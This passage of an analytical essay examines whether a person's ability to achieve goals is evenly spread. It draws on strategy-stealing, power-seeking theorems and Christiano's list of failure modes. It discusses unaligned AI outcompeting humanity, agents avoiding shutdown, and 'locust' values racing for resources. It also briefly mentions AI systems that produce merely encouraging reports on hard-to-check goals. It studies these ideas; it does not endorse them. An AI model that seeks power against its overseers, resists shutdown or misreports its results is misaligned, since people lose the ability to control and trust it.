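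Equal weights don't fully solve this, because one goal can be split into many. If we replace the best goal with six variants that differ only in the colour of the locomotives, each with a score of 0.90, the median is again 0.90. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, choose not to treat each final state of the world as a separate goal, because the resulting set would behave badly as the model of the world became more detailed. The only practical safeguard is to settle the list of goals before scoring anybody, and to describe them all at a similar level of detail.

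Some goals are beyond anyone's influence. A commenter on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* gave the example of maximising the number of perpetual motion machines. No procedure can build even one, so including that goal alongside paperclips makes every procedure look biased. Adding it to the nearly flat landscape, with a score of zero, raises the standard deviation from 0.013 to 0.19, but the ratio stays at 1.04 because the median is still 0.50. If we add six such goals to the original five, the median falls to zero and the ratio is undefined. Goals that come true whatever anybody does, such as the sun rising tomorrow, cause the same problem, because the person's efforts add nothing to them.

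Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their measure of individual power by adding over goals. They raise the probability of reaching each goal to a power (they suggest 2), add the results and take a logarithm. An unreachable goal contributes nothing, as one of their axioms requires. But their measure cannot replace the ratio, because under another of their axioms, moving ability from a weak goal to a strong one makes a person more powerful. Before the logarithm, the spiky landscape totals 0.85, while a flat landscape with the same average ability, 0.26 for each goal, totals 0.34.

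A simpler approach is to leave out the goals that no available plan could affect. This test must cover every plan available to the person, not only the one she would follow. If the vet could restore a railway but would never work out how, goals about railways stay in the set and count against her.

From here on, a person's specialisation is the highest value of V_P(pol(P)) − V_P(no-op) across goals P, divided by the median value, where V_P is the probability of reaching P within a stated time. The goals come from a list fixed in advance and have equal weight, and goals that no available plan could affect are left out. A ratio of 5 or more counts as overwhelming specialisation.

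### Committing to a course

A person's specialisation also depends on when we measure it. Turner gave the example of a maze in which half of the possible destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left and the other half behind one on the right. Suppose there are ten destinations. At the entrance, the person can reach any of them by choosing the door that leads to it, so their landscape is 1 for all ten, with a standard deviation of 0 and a ratio of 1. Once they have gone through the left-hand door, their landscape is 1 for the five destinations behind it and 0 for the other five. The standard deviation and the median are then both 0.5, and the ratio is 2.

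Turner argued that any policy that goes anywhere in this maze has to favour some destinations over others. A policy that stays at the entrance keeps every destination available but never reaches one.

The effect is stronger with more doors. Suppose each of the ten destinations has its own door, but someone who has gone through one can still reach any other destination with probability 0.2. After the choice, the landscape is 1 for one destination and 0.2 for the other nine, so the ratio is 5. The standard deviation is 0.24, less than half of what it was with two doors, although this person has narrowed their options much further.

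At eighteen, the vet could have trained as a vet, an engineer or a lawyer, so a landscape drawn then would have given each counterfactual version of her the training that suited her goal. Turner's claim is about people as they are now, after they have made some of these choices. The ten years she spent working with cows therefore count towards her specialisation, but her future choices don't, because each counterfactual version of her makes new choices to suit her own goal. How specialised she is now depends on how good her remaining routes to other goals are.

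## Deriving a bound from the premise

Turner's argument needs the premise that how much influence a person can gain depends little on their goal, but his conclusion is about how well the person can achieve each goal. The derivation here from the premise to the conclusion is a reconstruction, and its symbols and numbers are not Turner's.

### The four steps

Let I(P) be the flexible influence the vet would gain if P were her goal. Let A(P) be what her efforts add for P, compared with doing nothing. For now, assume she makes no serious mistakes in pursuing any goal.

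1. For most goals, her best plan is to gain flexible influence first and then spend it on the goal.
2. She can gain almost as much influence with one goal as with another. With goal P she gains at least a fraction 1 − e of what she would gain with goal Q, so I(P) ≥ (1 − e) × I(Q).
3. Influence is almost as useful for one goal as for another. At the best rate, a unit of influence adds k units of attainable utility, and no goal loses more than a fraction d of that. A(P) therefore lies between (1 − d) × k × I(P) and k × I(P).
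4. Let Q be the goal she can serve best and P the goal she can serve worst. A(Q) is at most k × I(Q). A(P) is at least (1 − d) × k × I(P), which by step 2 is at least (1 − d)(1 − e) × k × I(Q). Dividing one by the other gives the bound:

A(Q) / A(P) ≤ 1 / ((1 − e)(1 − d))

Suppose that e is 0.2 and d is 0.3. If the vet would gain 100 units of influence with her best goal, she would gain at least 80 with any other. After the loss in step 3, those 80 are worth at least 56. Her best score is therefore at most 100/56, or about 1.8, times her worst. Since k and I(Q) cancel in the division, the bound is the same for a rich person and a poor one with the same e and d.

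The bound also applies to specialisation, which compares the best score with the median, because the median is never below the worst score. At 1.8, the bound is far below the cut-off of 5. The conclusion holds even with quite large losses, since the bound reaches 5 only if (1 − e)(1 − d) falls to 0.2. That would happen if, for example, the vet lost half of her influence by changing goals and then 60% of the remainder in converting it.

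Using the median also allows for exceptions, so step 1 only has to hold for most goals. If the steps hold for the best goal and for more than half of the list, the median score obeys the bound, however badly the vet does on the rest. But the best goal can't be an exception, because if she can serve it without using influence, her score for it can rise above k × I(Q), and the bound fails.

### Trade makes a narrow skill useful for other goals

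Most of what a surgeon knows doesn't help her build a house, so step 3 looks implausible for someone with narrow training. Suppose that a surgeon does 100 units of good for her patients, as measured by a goal that values their health, and earns 100 for it. She then comes to want a large house. She gets 20 units' worth of house if she builds it herself, but if she keeps operating and pays builders, her 100 buys 90 units' worth, after the cost of finding the builders and checking their work.

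Without trade, her score for patients is five times her score for the house. If most other goals were like the house, she would be overwhelmingly specialised. With trade, the ratio is 100 to 90, or about 1.1. Trade has turned her specialised skill into a general ability, so another five years of surgical training would probably get her a bigger house, even though it would make her no better at laying bricks.

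This is a good reason for Turner to limit his claim to an individual among other agents. Alone on an island, the surgeon would have a very uneven landscape, and strategy-stealing would not help her because she would have nobody to sell an operation to. She needs people who want surgery and other people who can build.

Her wage must also reflect what her work is worth by the standard of her old goal. Suppose a hospice nurse also does 100 units of good for her patients, but her salary buys only 10 units' worth of anything else. Her pay is the same whatever she wants, so e is zero, yet her score for patients is ten times her score for most other goals. She is an exception to step 1, because she helps her patients best by nursing them, without gaining influence first. The vet may be another exception. If farmers pay her much less than the cows' health is worth by her own measure, she will be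 far better at serving cows than railways, and the premise about influence will still be true of her.

People often choose jobs that serve something they already care about, and some accept lower pay to do so. The goal they serve best is likely to be the one they can pursue directly, and this is the only exception the derivation cannot account for.

### How much earning power survives a change of occupation

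A vet who wants to restore railways can keep her practice and spend her earnings on railway track. But she may do better to work for a railway company, where she would meet the right people and learn the trade. There is good evidence on how much pay she would lose by switching.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, studied how far skills carry over between occupations in Germany. They treated each occupation as a mixture of tasks, such as negotiating, teaching or manual work. In a simplified version with two tasks, one occupation might be 75% analytical and another 50%. The difference is 25 percentage points, so a worker who moves between them keeps 75% of the skill gained from practising those tasks. They measured the real distances using surveys in which 30,000 employees described what they did at work. Bakers and cooks were close together, and the most distant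 move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

They combined these distances with social security records that followed more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. They then calculated how far the wage of a university graduate would fall if the graduate lost a job after ten years in the same occupation. It would fall by 12.3% after a move to a similar occupation (the 10th percentile of the distances that people actually moved) and by 30.1% after a move to a distant one (the 90th percentile). The estimates behind these figures come from workers whose workplaces had closed, which reduces the problem that people who choose to change jobs may differ from those who don't. These workers still had some choice over where they went next.

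Gathmann and Schönberg called these losses lower bounds, because the calculation leaves out the loss of a job that suited the worker well. The published version, *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010), kept the main conclusion that skills are more portable than economists had thought. It attributed up to 52% of wage growth to skills that workers can partly take to occupations with similar tasks.

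If the larger loss applied to all of the vet's influence, e would be about 0.3. With d also at 0.3, the bound would be about 2.0. Her pay would have to fall by 80% for the loss of earnings alone to raise the bound to 5.

However, the study tests the transfer of skills, not goals. The workers had lost their jobs, and nothing in the data suggests that their goals had also changed. The vet has a new goal but still has her old job, so she would accept a 30% pay cut only if the move helped the railways enough to make up for it. The figure is pessimistic in that respect, but it may be optimistic in others. Wages don't reflect the loss of professional friends or a good reputation among farmers. Most of the younger workers had been working for less than eight years, so they had less to lose than someone late in a career. The distances also come from moves that people actually made, and people tend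 to avoid moves that would ruin them. The study makes a moderate e plausible for money, which is only one part of flexible influence.

### Whether most goals call for influence

Step 1 is close to the older idea of *instrumental convergence*, that some means, such as money or staying alive, help with a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for a simplified agent that moves between a finite number of situations and gets a reward for each.

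Their proof works by rearranging rewards. For example, an agent at a fork can turn left, where there is one place to settle, or right, where there are two. It will settle wherever the reward is highest. If the three places have different rewards and the one on the left is best, swapping its reward with that of a place on the right makes turning right best. Every arrangement that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some arrangements that favour the right have no such partner. Turning right is best in four of the six possible arrangements.

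In general, Turner and colleagues showed that when one choice keeps open a suitably matched but larger set of options than another, it is best under at least half of the ways to shuffle any set of rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that more options can make this majority larger. In one small environment, they raised the lower bound on the share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

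These results give some support to step 1, since people who save money or make allies are largely keeping their options open. But they can't replace the rest of the derivation. Turner and colleagues define an agent's POWER, roughly, as its average ability across a range of goals, and an average doesn't show how much ability varies from goal to goal. The landscape with one score of 0.90 and four of 0.10 has the same average as one where all five scores are 0.26.

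An average can also mislead about what most goals require, which is what Step 1 is about. A few goals that benefit enormously from an opportunity can raise the average even when most goals are better served by ignoring it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises the use of these theorems in arguments about AI. He separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve many different goals. The other is that many agents would actually pursue those things. He is sure that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. The argument that AI systems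 will take over requires a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. He argues that the theorems don't establish this, partly because they mainly concern agents that avoid being shut down.

Step 1 needs only the claim that Thorstad accepts. Turner's landscape applies to someone already pursuing the goal in question, so step 1 doesn't require predicting what anyone will want. A person's scruples are part of their goal. Someone who wants to restore railways honestly has a different goal from someone who wants to restore them by any means, and will score plans differently.

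Even so, two of Thorstad's objections weaken the theorems as evidence for step 1. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is best for most arrangements of rewards. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then they could no longer argue from the number of states, as the argument about shutdown does. Splitting a goal about railways into six goals that differ only in the colour of the locomotives raises the same kind of problem.

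Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle could swap those numbers, but he could not easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but makes him very little more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, the goals the vet might plausibly have had are not a random selection of shuffled rewards, so a theorem about most shuffles can't show that step 1 holds for most of the goals on her list.

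The better evidence for step 1 is ordinary experience. People who want to reopen a railway line need money, allies and knowledge, and so do people who want to stop it from reopening. People also need these things to run for office, care for a sick parent or put on an opera. The theorems usefully show that this pattern doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human psychology, but they add little to what experience already shows about the goals people actually have.

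### When influence converts unevenly

The derivation also assumes a linear scale, on which twice as much influence always adds twice as much attainable utility, but many goals don't work like that. The table shows the chance of achieving each of three invented goals with a given share of the world's influence.

| Goal | What it takes | Chance with 1% of influence | Chance with 50% of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
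| Easily satisfied: restore one small locomotive | A tiny share is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional: win a contest in which each party's chance equals its share of influence | Every extra bit helps equally | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing: control every railway on Earth | Nothing less than all the influence is enough | 0 | 0 |

Someone with 1% of the world's influence has that 1% regardless of which goal they hold, so the premise is exactly true of them and e is zero. But they score 1 on an easily satisfied goal, 0.01 on a proportional goal and 0 on an all-or-nothing goal. The list excludes the all-or-nothing goal if no plan available to them could affect it. If the list then has one easily satisfied goal and four proportional ones, their specialisation is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. If it has four easily satisfied goals and one proportional goal, their specialisation is 1.

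The first list would give a ratio of only 2 for a person with half of the world's influence, but eight billion for a person with an equal share among eight billion people. Uneven conversion therefore matters most for people with little influence, which is almost everybody.

A spike like this comes from how difficult the goals are, not from the person's training or talents. Restoring a locomotive is easy and winning that contest is hard, so anyone with the same influence would have the same landscape. Dividing each score by what a typical person with the same influence would achieve would remove the spike. But like Hubinger's percentile scale, it would also hide how far the person can achieve each goal, so these spikes count.

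Grouping goals by how they convert influence into success helps bound the ratio between the best and worst goals in a group, but only for some conversion curves. If every goal in the group has the same curve, with diminishing returns, losing 20% of influence reduces attainable utility by at most 20%. The ratio is then at most 1.25, the same limit as if success were proportional to influence. If success rises with the square of influence, the limit is about 1.56. A sharp threshold removes the limit. If a goal takes 90 units of influence and the vet would gain 100 with one version of it but only 80 with another, she is certain to achieve the first version and has no chance at the second.

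The closest published work on this problem is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which partly defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities over outcomes. He proved that if one position offers everything another does and more in every direction, any agent that cares which outcome occurs will prefer it. Money may come close to this, because it can improve the odds of whatever its owner wants. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proved that no ranking of positions by power can settle all of these cases without some information about the agent's goals.

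His example compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at one twelfth each. An agent that is easy to please, liking nine outcomes and dreading the tenth, can guarantee a good outcome in the first position but has only a 92% chance of one in the second. An agent that is hard to please, liking only one outcome, has an 11% chance of getting it in the first position and a 25% chance in the second.

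Neither position gives more influence in a sense that both agents could accept. This complicates the derivation, which treats I(P) as an amount of one thing that every goal can use. Money partly avoids this problem, since the same sum can buy either insurance against the worst outcome or a better chance of the best. Political allies and specialised knowledge are harder to measure on a single scale.

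Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. He thinks we may learn relatively little from it in a world where many parties hold power and nobody can hope for nearly all of it. Turner's claim is about people in such a world. Other people help his argument because the surgeon can trade with them, but they also keep her share of influence small, which makes uneven conversion worse.

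Wei Dai had noticed a similar gap in the discussion of Christiano's post. He distinguished the claim that people can gain as much influence as an unaligned AI from the stronger claim that this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome, and thought that readers, himself included, sometimes conflated the two. Turner's short argument similarly moves from influence to utility for one person with many possible goals. By itself, the premise implies only that the influence the person could gain for one goal is at most 1/(1 − e) times what they could gain for another. It limits differences in attainable utility only across goals that convert influence into utility in much the same way, and only if utility doesn't jump sharply between those two levels of influence.

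## Which failures favour some goals over others

The bound depends on e, the share of influence that the vet loses by having a less favoured goal. Christiano listed eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, and several could make e large. But a failure can harm the vet a lot without making her more specialised. If she breaks her leg, she will treat fewer cows and restore less railway. A failure counts against Turner's claim only if it hurts some goals more than others.

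### Sorting the failures

Specialisation is a person's best score divided by their median score, so a loss that reduces their score on every goal by the same fraction doesn't change their specialisation. The table shows how various losses affect an invented set of scores.

| What happens | Attainable utility for the five goals | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.5 |
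| Every goal loses half | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Every goal loses 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Every goal except the best loses half | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Only the two worst goals lose half | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Only the best goal loses half | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.3 |

Losing 0.20 on every goal makes the person more specialised, because it removes a third of the best score but half of the median. "Equally" therefore has to mean "in the same proportion". The last two rows show that a failure can depend on the goal without undermining Turner's claim. It creates a spike only if it lowers the person's score on the typical goal but not on the best one, or if it raises the score on the best goal alone.

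### Understanding a plan and carrying it out

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, AI safety researcher Mark Xu describes two general obstacles to copying a rival. He imagines a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. As in Taylor's proof, the fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine equal parts and use each the way the competitor uses its $100,000, and so keep about nine tenths of the money.

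A fund can't copy a competitor's strategy if the competitor hides its methods. Even if the fund understands the strategy, it may be unable to carry it out. For example, the competitor may be training a machine-learning model on past prices, while the fund has no competent engineers.

Xu points out that a better understanding can make up for a lack of skill. A fund without engineers gains little from hearing that its competitor trains a model, but it could do the same if it had the competitor's code and data. A brilliant fund needs far less information, and might only need to be told to make as much money as possible.

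Usually, neither obstacle depends on the goal. Suppose a neighbour of the vet gets rich by buying run-down farms, and she can't work out how he chooses them. This is true whether she cares about cows or railways, and the money she misses would have been equally useful for either goal, so the obstacle makes her less able to achieve any goal she might have.

The exception is a plan that serves one goal directly. The vet can read a successful animal charity's annual report and fill in most of what it leaves out, because she knows how to run a vaccination programme. But if a railway trust's report mentions in one line that the trust obtained a safety certificate, her training won't help her work out how to get one. She can pay someone who knows, so the loss is roughly the cost of that advice, plus whatever she wastes on bad advice before she can recognise good advice.

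Xu also considers plans that do nothing to increase anyone's power, such as making paperclips. He isn't worried about these, because if people accidentally give 10% of the world's power to an AI that spends it on paperclips, they lose only that 10%. But such plans matter a lot for a claim about specialisation, because the landscape shows success at goals. Someone who can make paperclips superbly without first gaining power has a spike at paperclips.

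He also notes that what counts as power depends on one's values. An AI might become more powerful if everybody died, but humanity would not, so people can't copy a plan to kill everybody. Xu suggests copying the thinking that produced the plan instead of the plan, much as Taylor suggested copying a rule for gaining resources. That helps if the same thinking would produce an equally good plan for the other goal, but such a plan may not exist.

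### Christiano's eleven failures

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the failures into three overlapping groups. In the first, some goals make it easier to gather influence. In the second, the contest lacks the fixed total that Taylor's theorems require. In the third, people want things other than long-run influence, such as staying alive. He left out two failures, value drift over generations and the possibility of simulations.

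The table roughly follows Christiano's grouping. Its second and third columns apply each failure to the counterfactual versions of one person. This is a reconstruction, since Christiano was comparing people with an unaligned AI.

| What fails | Does it depend on the goal? | Which goals gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment: people can build capable AI but can't choose what it pursues | Yes, unless AI is equally useless for every goal on the list | Goals whose success is easy to check |
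| Other alignment problems: institutions pursue agendas of their own | Yes | Goals with a good short-term measure |
| Coordination: some groups agree on what to do more easily than others | Yes | Goals that are simple to state |
| Asymmetric persuasion: some values are easier to argue for | Yes | Goals that are easy to sell to other people |
| Human fragility: an enemy can kill the people whose wishes count | Slightly, since most goals need their holder alive for a while | Goals that don't need living people |
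| Persuasion as fragility: an enemy can change what those people want | Yes | Goals written down in advance |
| Other preferences: people also care about the present and about how they get resources | Partly, since some of these wants come with every goal | Goals without scruples |
| Value-sensitive bargaining, including threats and wasteful conflict | Yes | Goals whose holders lose little if talks fail |
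| Recklessness: some people accept risks that others can't | Yes | Goals that don't need the world to survive |
| Value drift: later generations want something else | Only for goals that outlast their holder | Goals that leave the choice to later generations |
| Simulations: civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations and matter there | Unclear | Unclear |

Almost every row in the table describes a failure that favours some goals over others. This is to be expected, because Christiano was looking for ways in which an AI with one goal could overtake people with others. The rows on bargaining and recklessness apply to contests where the total payoff is not fixed. For instance, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a group that values many lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

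The table doesn't show how large each effect is for one person. Some failures that are alarming in a contest between people and machines have small effects when we compare how well the same vet can pursue different goals.

### Goals that are easy to check

Christiano thought AI alignment was the most important item on his list. If every clever AI inevitably tried to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would serve someone who wanted paperclips very well, but people with other goals could not use the same strategy to get what they wanted.

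Such a complete failure would not make the vet more specialised, because AI would be equally useless to her for cows, railways and everything else, unless one of her goals is to make paperclips. Partial success is more likely to create spikes. Suppose people can get AI systems to do good work only when the results are easy to check. If the vet wants ten miles of track, she can measure what was built. But if she wants the county's children to grow up kinder to animals, she may wait fifteen years to learn whether a programme worked. In the meantime, an AI system that merely produced encouraging reports would look just as good as one whose programme was working.

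Money is easy to check too, so the vet can use AI to earn it whatever her goal is. Her disadvantage comes when she spends it on a goal that is hard to check. Suppose that £1,000 adds one percentage point to her chance of getting the track, but only 0.4 points to her chance of making the children kinder, because she has to supervise that work herself. If most of her other goals are like the second one, her specialisation is 2.5. If better AI then triples what her money buys for the track and does nothing for the rest, her specialisation rises to 7.5, although she hasn't changed. If most of her goals are easy to check, the median rises along with the best score, and only the hard-to-check goals lag behind.

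Christiano saw a similar problem with institutions. If it is easier to build an effective institution around some values than around others, those values have a lasting advantage, and society could end up pursuing elaborate versions of short-term metrics. He thought this was a real problem but less serious than AI alignment, because institutions are weak compared with the people in them. A company with 10,000 staff may be cleverer than any one of them, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends. Bureaucracies can drift from what anybody wants, but they are poor at acquiring resources or defending themselves.

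This is a good reason to doubt that institutions will push people aside, but it gives less support to Turner's claim. A dairy company that faithfully serves its shareholders is still much better at producing milk than at making a village less lonely, and the vet has to work through organisations like that whatever her goals are.

### Goals that are simple to share

Christiano credited Wei Dai with another way for simple goals to gain an advantage. Suppose unaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and their values are easy to write down. They can agree on an explicit compromise and act as a single, very efficient coalition. The people who hold the other 99% may not be able to form 99 coalitions that work as well.

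Christiano didn't expect this to be a big problem, because people can gather influence together without agreeing on what it is for. They can share out what they earn, hold a lottery for control of all of it, or allow votes to overrule certain uses of it. Partners in a veterinary practice, for example, split the profits and spend their shares as they like. He added that such arrangements work much better among people who trust one another or want fairly similar things.

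He also pointed out that the damage is limited by how much more a united coalition can achieve with the same resources. If perfect agreement would make a group 20% more effective, a simple goal gains at most a factor of 1.2 from that agreement.

Persuasion has no such obvious limit. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of subtle values. People with the simple ideology can then gain followers in a way that people with subtle values can't copy. Christiano considered this ultimately more important than the danger of being manipulated oneself, because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He had mixed feelings about how bad it was, because he endorsed some of the argument and deliberation through which people change their minds.

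It matters whether people support the vet herself or her goal. A poster of a sick calf will probably raise more money than a poster of a signal box, and if she wants railways, she can't honestly collect money for calves and spend it on signals. But she can treat the calf, bill the farmer and spend that money on whatever she likes. The premise that influence depends little on a person's goal is therefore much more likely to hold for wages than for donations, votes and volunteers.

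### Popular goals

Some plans rely on allies who share the planner's values. A rival can copy such a plan only if the rival's values are just as common. Christiano therefore concluded that a large group can copy a small group's plans, but the small group often can't copy the large group's.

Suppose the vet has a base influence of 1, and each ally who shares her goal adds 0.05. Her influence is then 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95 for a goal with 59 allies and 1.05 for a goal with one. The popular goal's sixty supporters can copy anything the unpopular goal's two supporters do, if necessary by splitting into thirty pairs, but the two can't copy a plan that takes sixty people.

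So the vet loses nothing by moving from the unpopular goal to the popular one, but she loses 73% of her influence by moving the other way. Step 2 of the derivation requires the loss to be small in both directions. With e at 0.73 and d still at 0.3, the bound is about 5.3, which is past the cut-off.

But the bound describes the worst case, and her specialisation depends on the rest of the list. The table is based on the assumption that influence converts into success equally well for every goal.

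| Allies for each of the five goals | Influence | Best ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 59, 20, 12, 5, 1 | 3.95, 2.00, 1.60, 1.25, 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 59, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.95, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 | 3.8 |

The second list would be overwhelmingly uneven if the popular goal had 85 allies. The goals a person might plausibly come to have are usually ones that some people around them already hold, so the first list is the better guide. Still, the example shows that a person is better at achieving popular goals even when their talents and training don't favour those goals.

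Popularity also works against spikes, because a popular goal may succeed without the vet and specialisation counts only what her efforts add. Suppose sixty determined people will reopen the railway with probability 0.90 without her and 0.95 with her, so she adds 0.05. If nobody else cares about mending the church organ, and she has a 40% chance of managing it alone, she adds 0.40. That makes her eight times better at the unpopular goal. The 0.05 per ally in the earlier example must therefore mean help that people give to her plans and would otherwise have withheld. Allies who carry on with their own work make the goal more likely to succeed, but they don't make her better at it.

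### Goals that need people, and people who want other things

An enemy can attack an AI that does whatever Paul wants by killing Paul or talking him into wanting something else. A paperclip-making AI lacks this weakness. Christiano observed that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. He thought that putting people into storage and reviving them later would be workable, though most people would hate to live in a world that required it. Manipulation is easier to defend against in principle, because people can talk to one another only under tightly controlled conditions, but they may mind that far more than physical isolation from something dangerous.

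These threats hardly affect the vet's specialisation over twenty years. Nearly all of her goals require her to be alive and in her right mind for most of that time, so a threat to her reduces her ability to achieve nearly all of them. Over two centuries, the differences between goals would be larger. If she wanted a particular line reopened, she could leave her money to a trust with instructions to do that. But if she wanted her descendants to have whatever they would choose after careful thought, she couldn't write the instructions now, and anyone who could influence her descendants could redirect the money.

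Value drift has a similar effect. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to achieve them, whereas one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to keep civilisation from doing anything rash. Christiano called value drift the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past, but he didn't worry about it much. Our own values came from many generations giving way to the next, so he was inclined to give way in turn. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, and that handing over to the next generation would then be optional.

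The courtesy is a reason not to mind value drift, but it doesn't help the noble with specific wishes. On a landscape that covers several centuries, his goals still score far below those of the noble who trusted his descendants. This is another reason to state a time limit before calling anyone specialised.

People also spend resources on the present. If AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to the long run, while people hold 99% and devote a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total long-run effort. Christiano replied that this gives the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't affect the contest after that, and that a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this too glib because, if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long run, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of the future's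 potential value.

Most of this cancels out when we compare the vet with herself. She will want sleep, holidays and time with her family whichever goal she has, and if they take half of her effort, they halve every score. Scruples about how to get resources don't cancel, because a version of her who will restore railways only by honest means has fewer plans to choose from than one who will forge a planning application. Christiano accepted that strong preferences of this kind probably violate strategy-stealing, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expected the effect to be small, because he thought most short-term preferences are compatible with gathering and defending resources, but he wasn't confident.

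### When the same goals keep winning

Most of these advantages are individually too small to make the vet overwhelmingly specialised, but together they could be enough, because they tend to favour the same goals. A goal that is simple to state is often easy to check, easy to explain to strangers and, partly for that reason, popular. Reopening a particular railway line has all of these advantages, while making a village less lonely has few.

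Suppose that the best goal gains a factor of 1.5 over the median from being easy to check, 1.2 from easy agreement and 2.5 from popularity. If the factors multiply, its advantage is 4.5. If the median goal also converts influence into success 30% less well, the advantage rises to 6.4. If the three factors had instead gone to three different goals, the largest advantage would be 2.5, or 3.6 with the same difference in conversion.

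Nobody has measured any of these factors for people, and multiplying them probably overstates the total, since a simple goal may be popular partly because it is easy to agree on. But the calculation shows that even if each failure on Christiano's list is modest, Turner's claim also requires the failures to favour different goals, or to favour the same ones only slightly.

### Values that expand for their own sake

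The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a more extreme advantage in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco about whether good values can survive competition in the long run. He distinguished two threats to them. One is an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. The other is a failure of strategy-stealing, in which one party has an advantage because of what it wants. That party may have no reason to agree to stop.

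His main example was agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. He called them locusts, a name he later regretted. An AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants everybody to be happy can gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in what they do with them at the end. If burning up an entire galaxy would get a party to the next one 1% faster, the AI and the person would both refuse, because they want something left to use. Locusts would do it gladly, and nobody could bargain them out of it, because they like burning things.

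Even a 1% difference in speed could matter enormously. If the first party to reach a galaxy takes all of it, a party that is always slightly faster takes every galaxy the two sides are racing for.

In the derivation, locusts have a small advantage in d and possibly a huge one in e. People with other goals lose some influence when they convert it into what they want, while locusts want influence for its own sake and have nothing to convert. With d at 0.3, this advantage is at most a factor of about 1.4. The advantage in e comes from plans that gain influence by destroying the things that other people wanted to use it for.

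Carlsmith also listed some less exotic advantages. An agent may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, or to cause suffering, to reach its goal. It may save resources by not caring whether its values change over time. It may also get ahead by acting without stopping to think, even though it would regret its choices if it did. He noted that the record of liberal societies competing well with dictatorships, which reassures some people, covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political systems.

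In the discussion afterwards, one listener said that the strategy-stealing assumption seemed obviously crazy, since someone might want only the solution to a nearly impossible mathematical puzzle. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption can't hold for every value system. He also admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible values, and that rival might never appear in a real contest.

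The same issue affects how we measure specialisation. The ratio uses the highest score on the list of goals, so adding one locust-like goal could raise it a lot, even if no person would ever have that goal. Limiting the list to goals that people might plausibly come to have avoids the problem, although it should probably include wanting to be rich or powerful for its own sake, since some people do.

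One commenter on the talk thought that locusts would do less damage than Carlsmith feared, because defence is probably easier than attack in space. He argued that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever holds a region can defend it with a small part of what it contains. He put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would reduce the future's value by about 20%. This estimate assumes that the future is lost if attack is easier and safe if defence is.

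*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a physical reason for this. An invading ship has to slow down when it arrives, and it can't count on finding equipment there to help. So it must carry its braking fuel the whole way, and the attacker must also bring that fuel up to speed. If stopping one tonne of ship takes nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives, while the defender's industry is already there.

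This reply has gaps. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, and that some physical chain reaction might let a small party destroy almost everything. Also, strong defences protect only what a party already holds. If the first party to reach a galaxy can keep it for good, the race to get there matters more, and so does a 1% advantage in speed. The commenter worried that such a race would disadvantage people who want to reflect before launching. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like values, and he found the amount of control this might take frightening.

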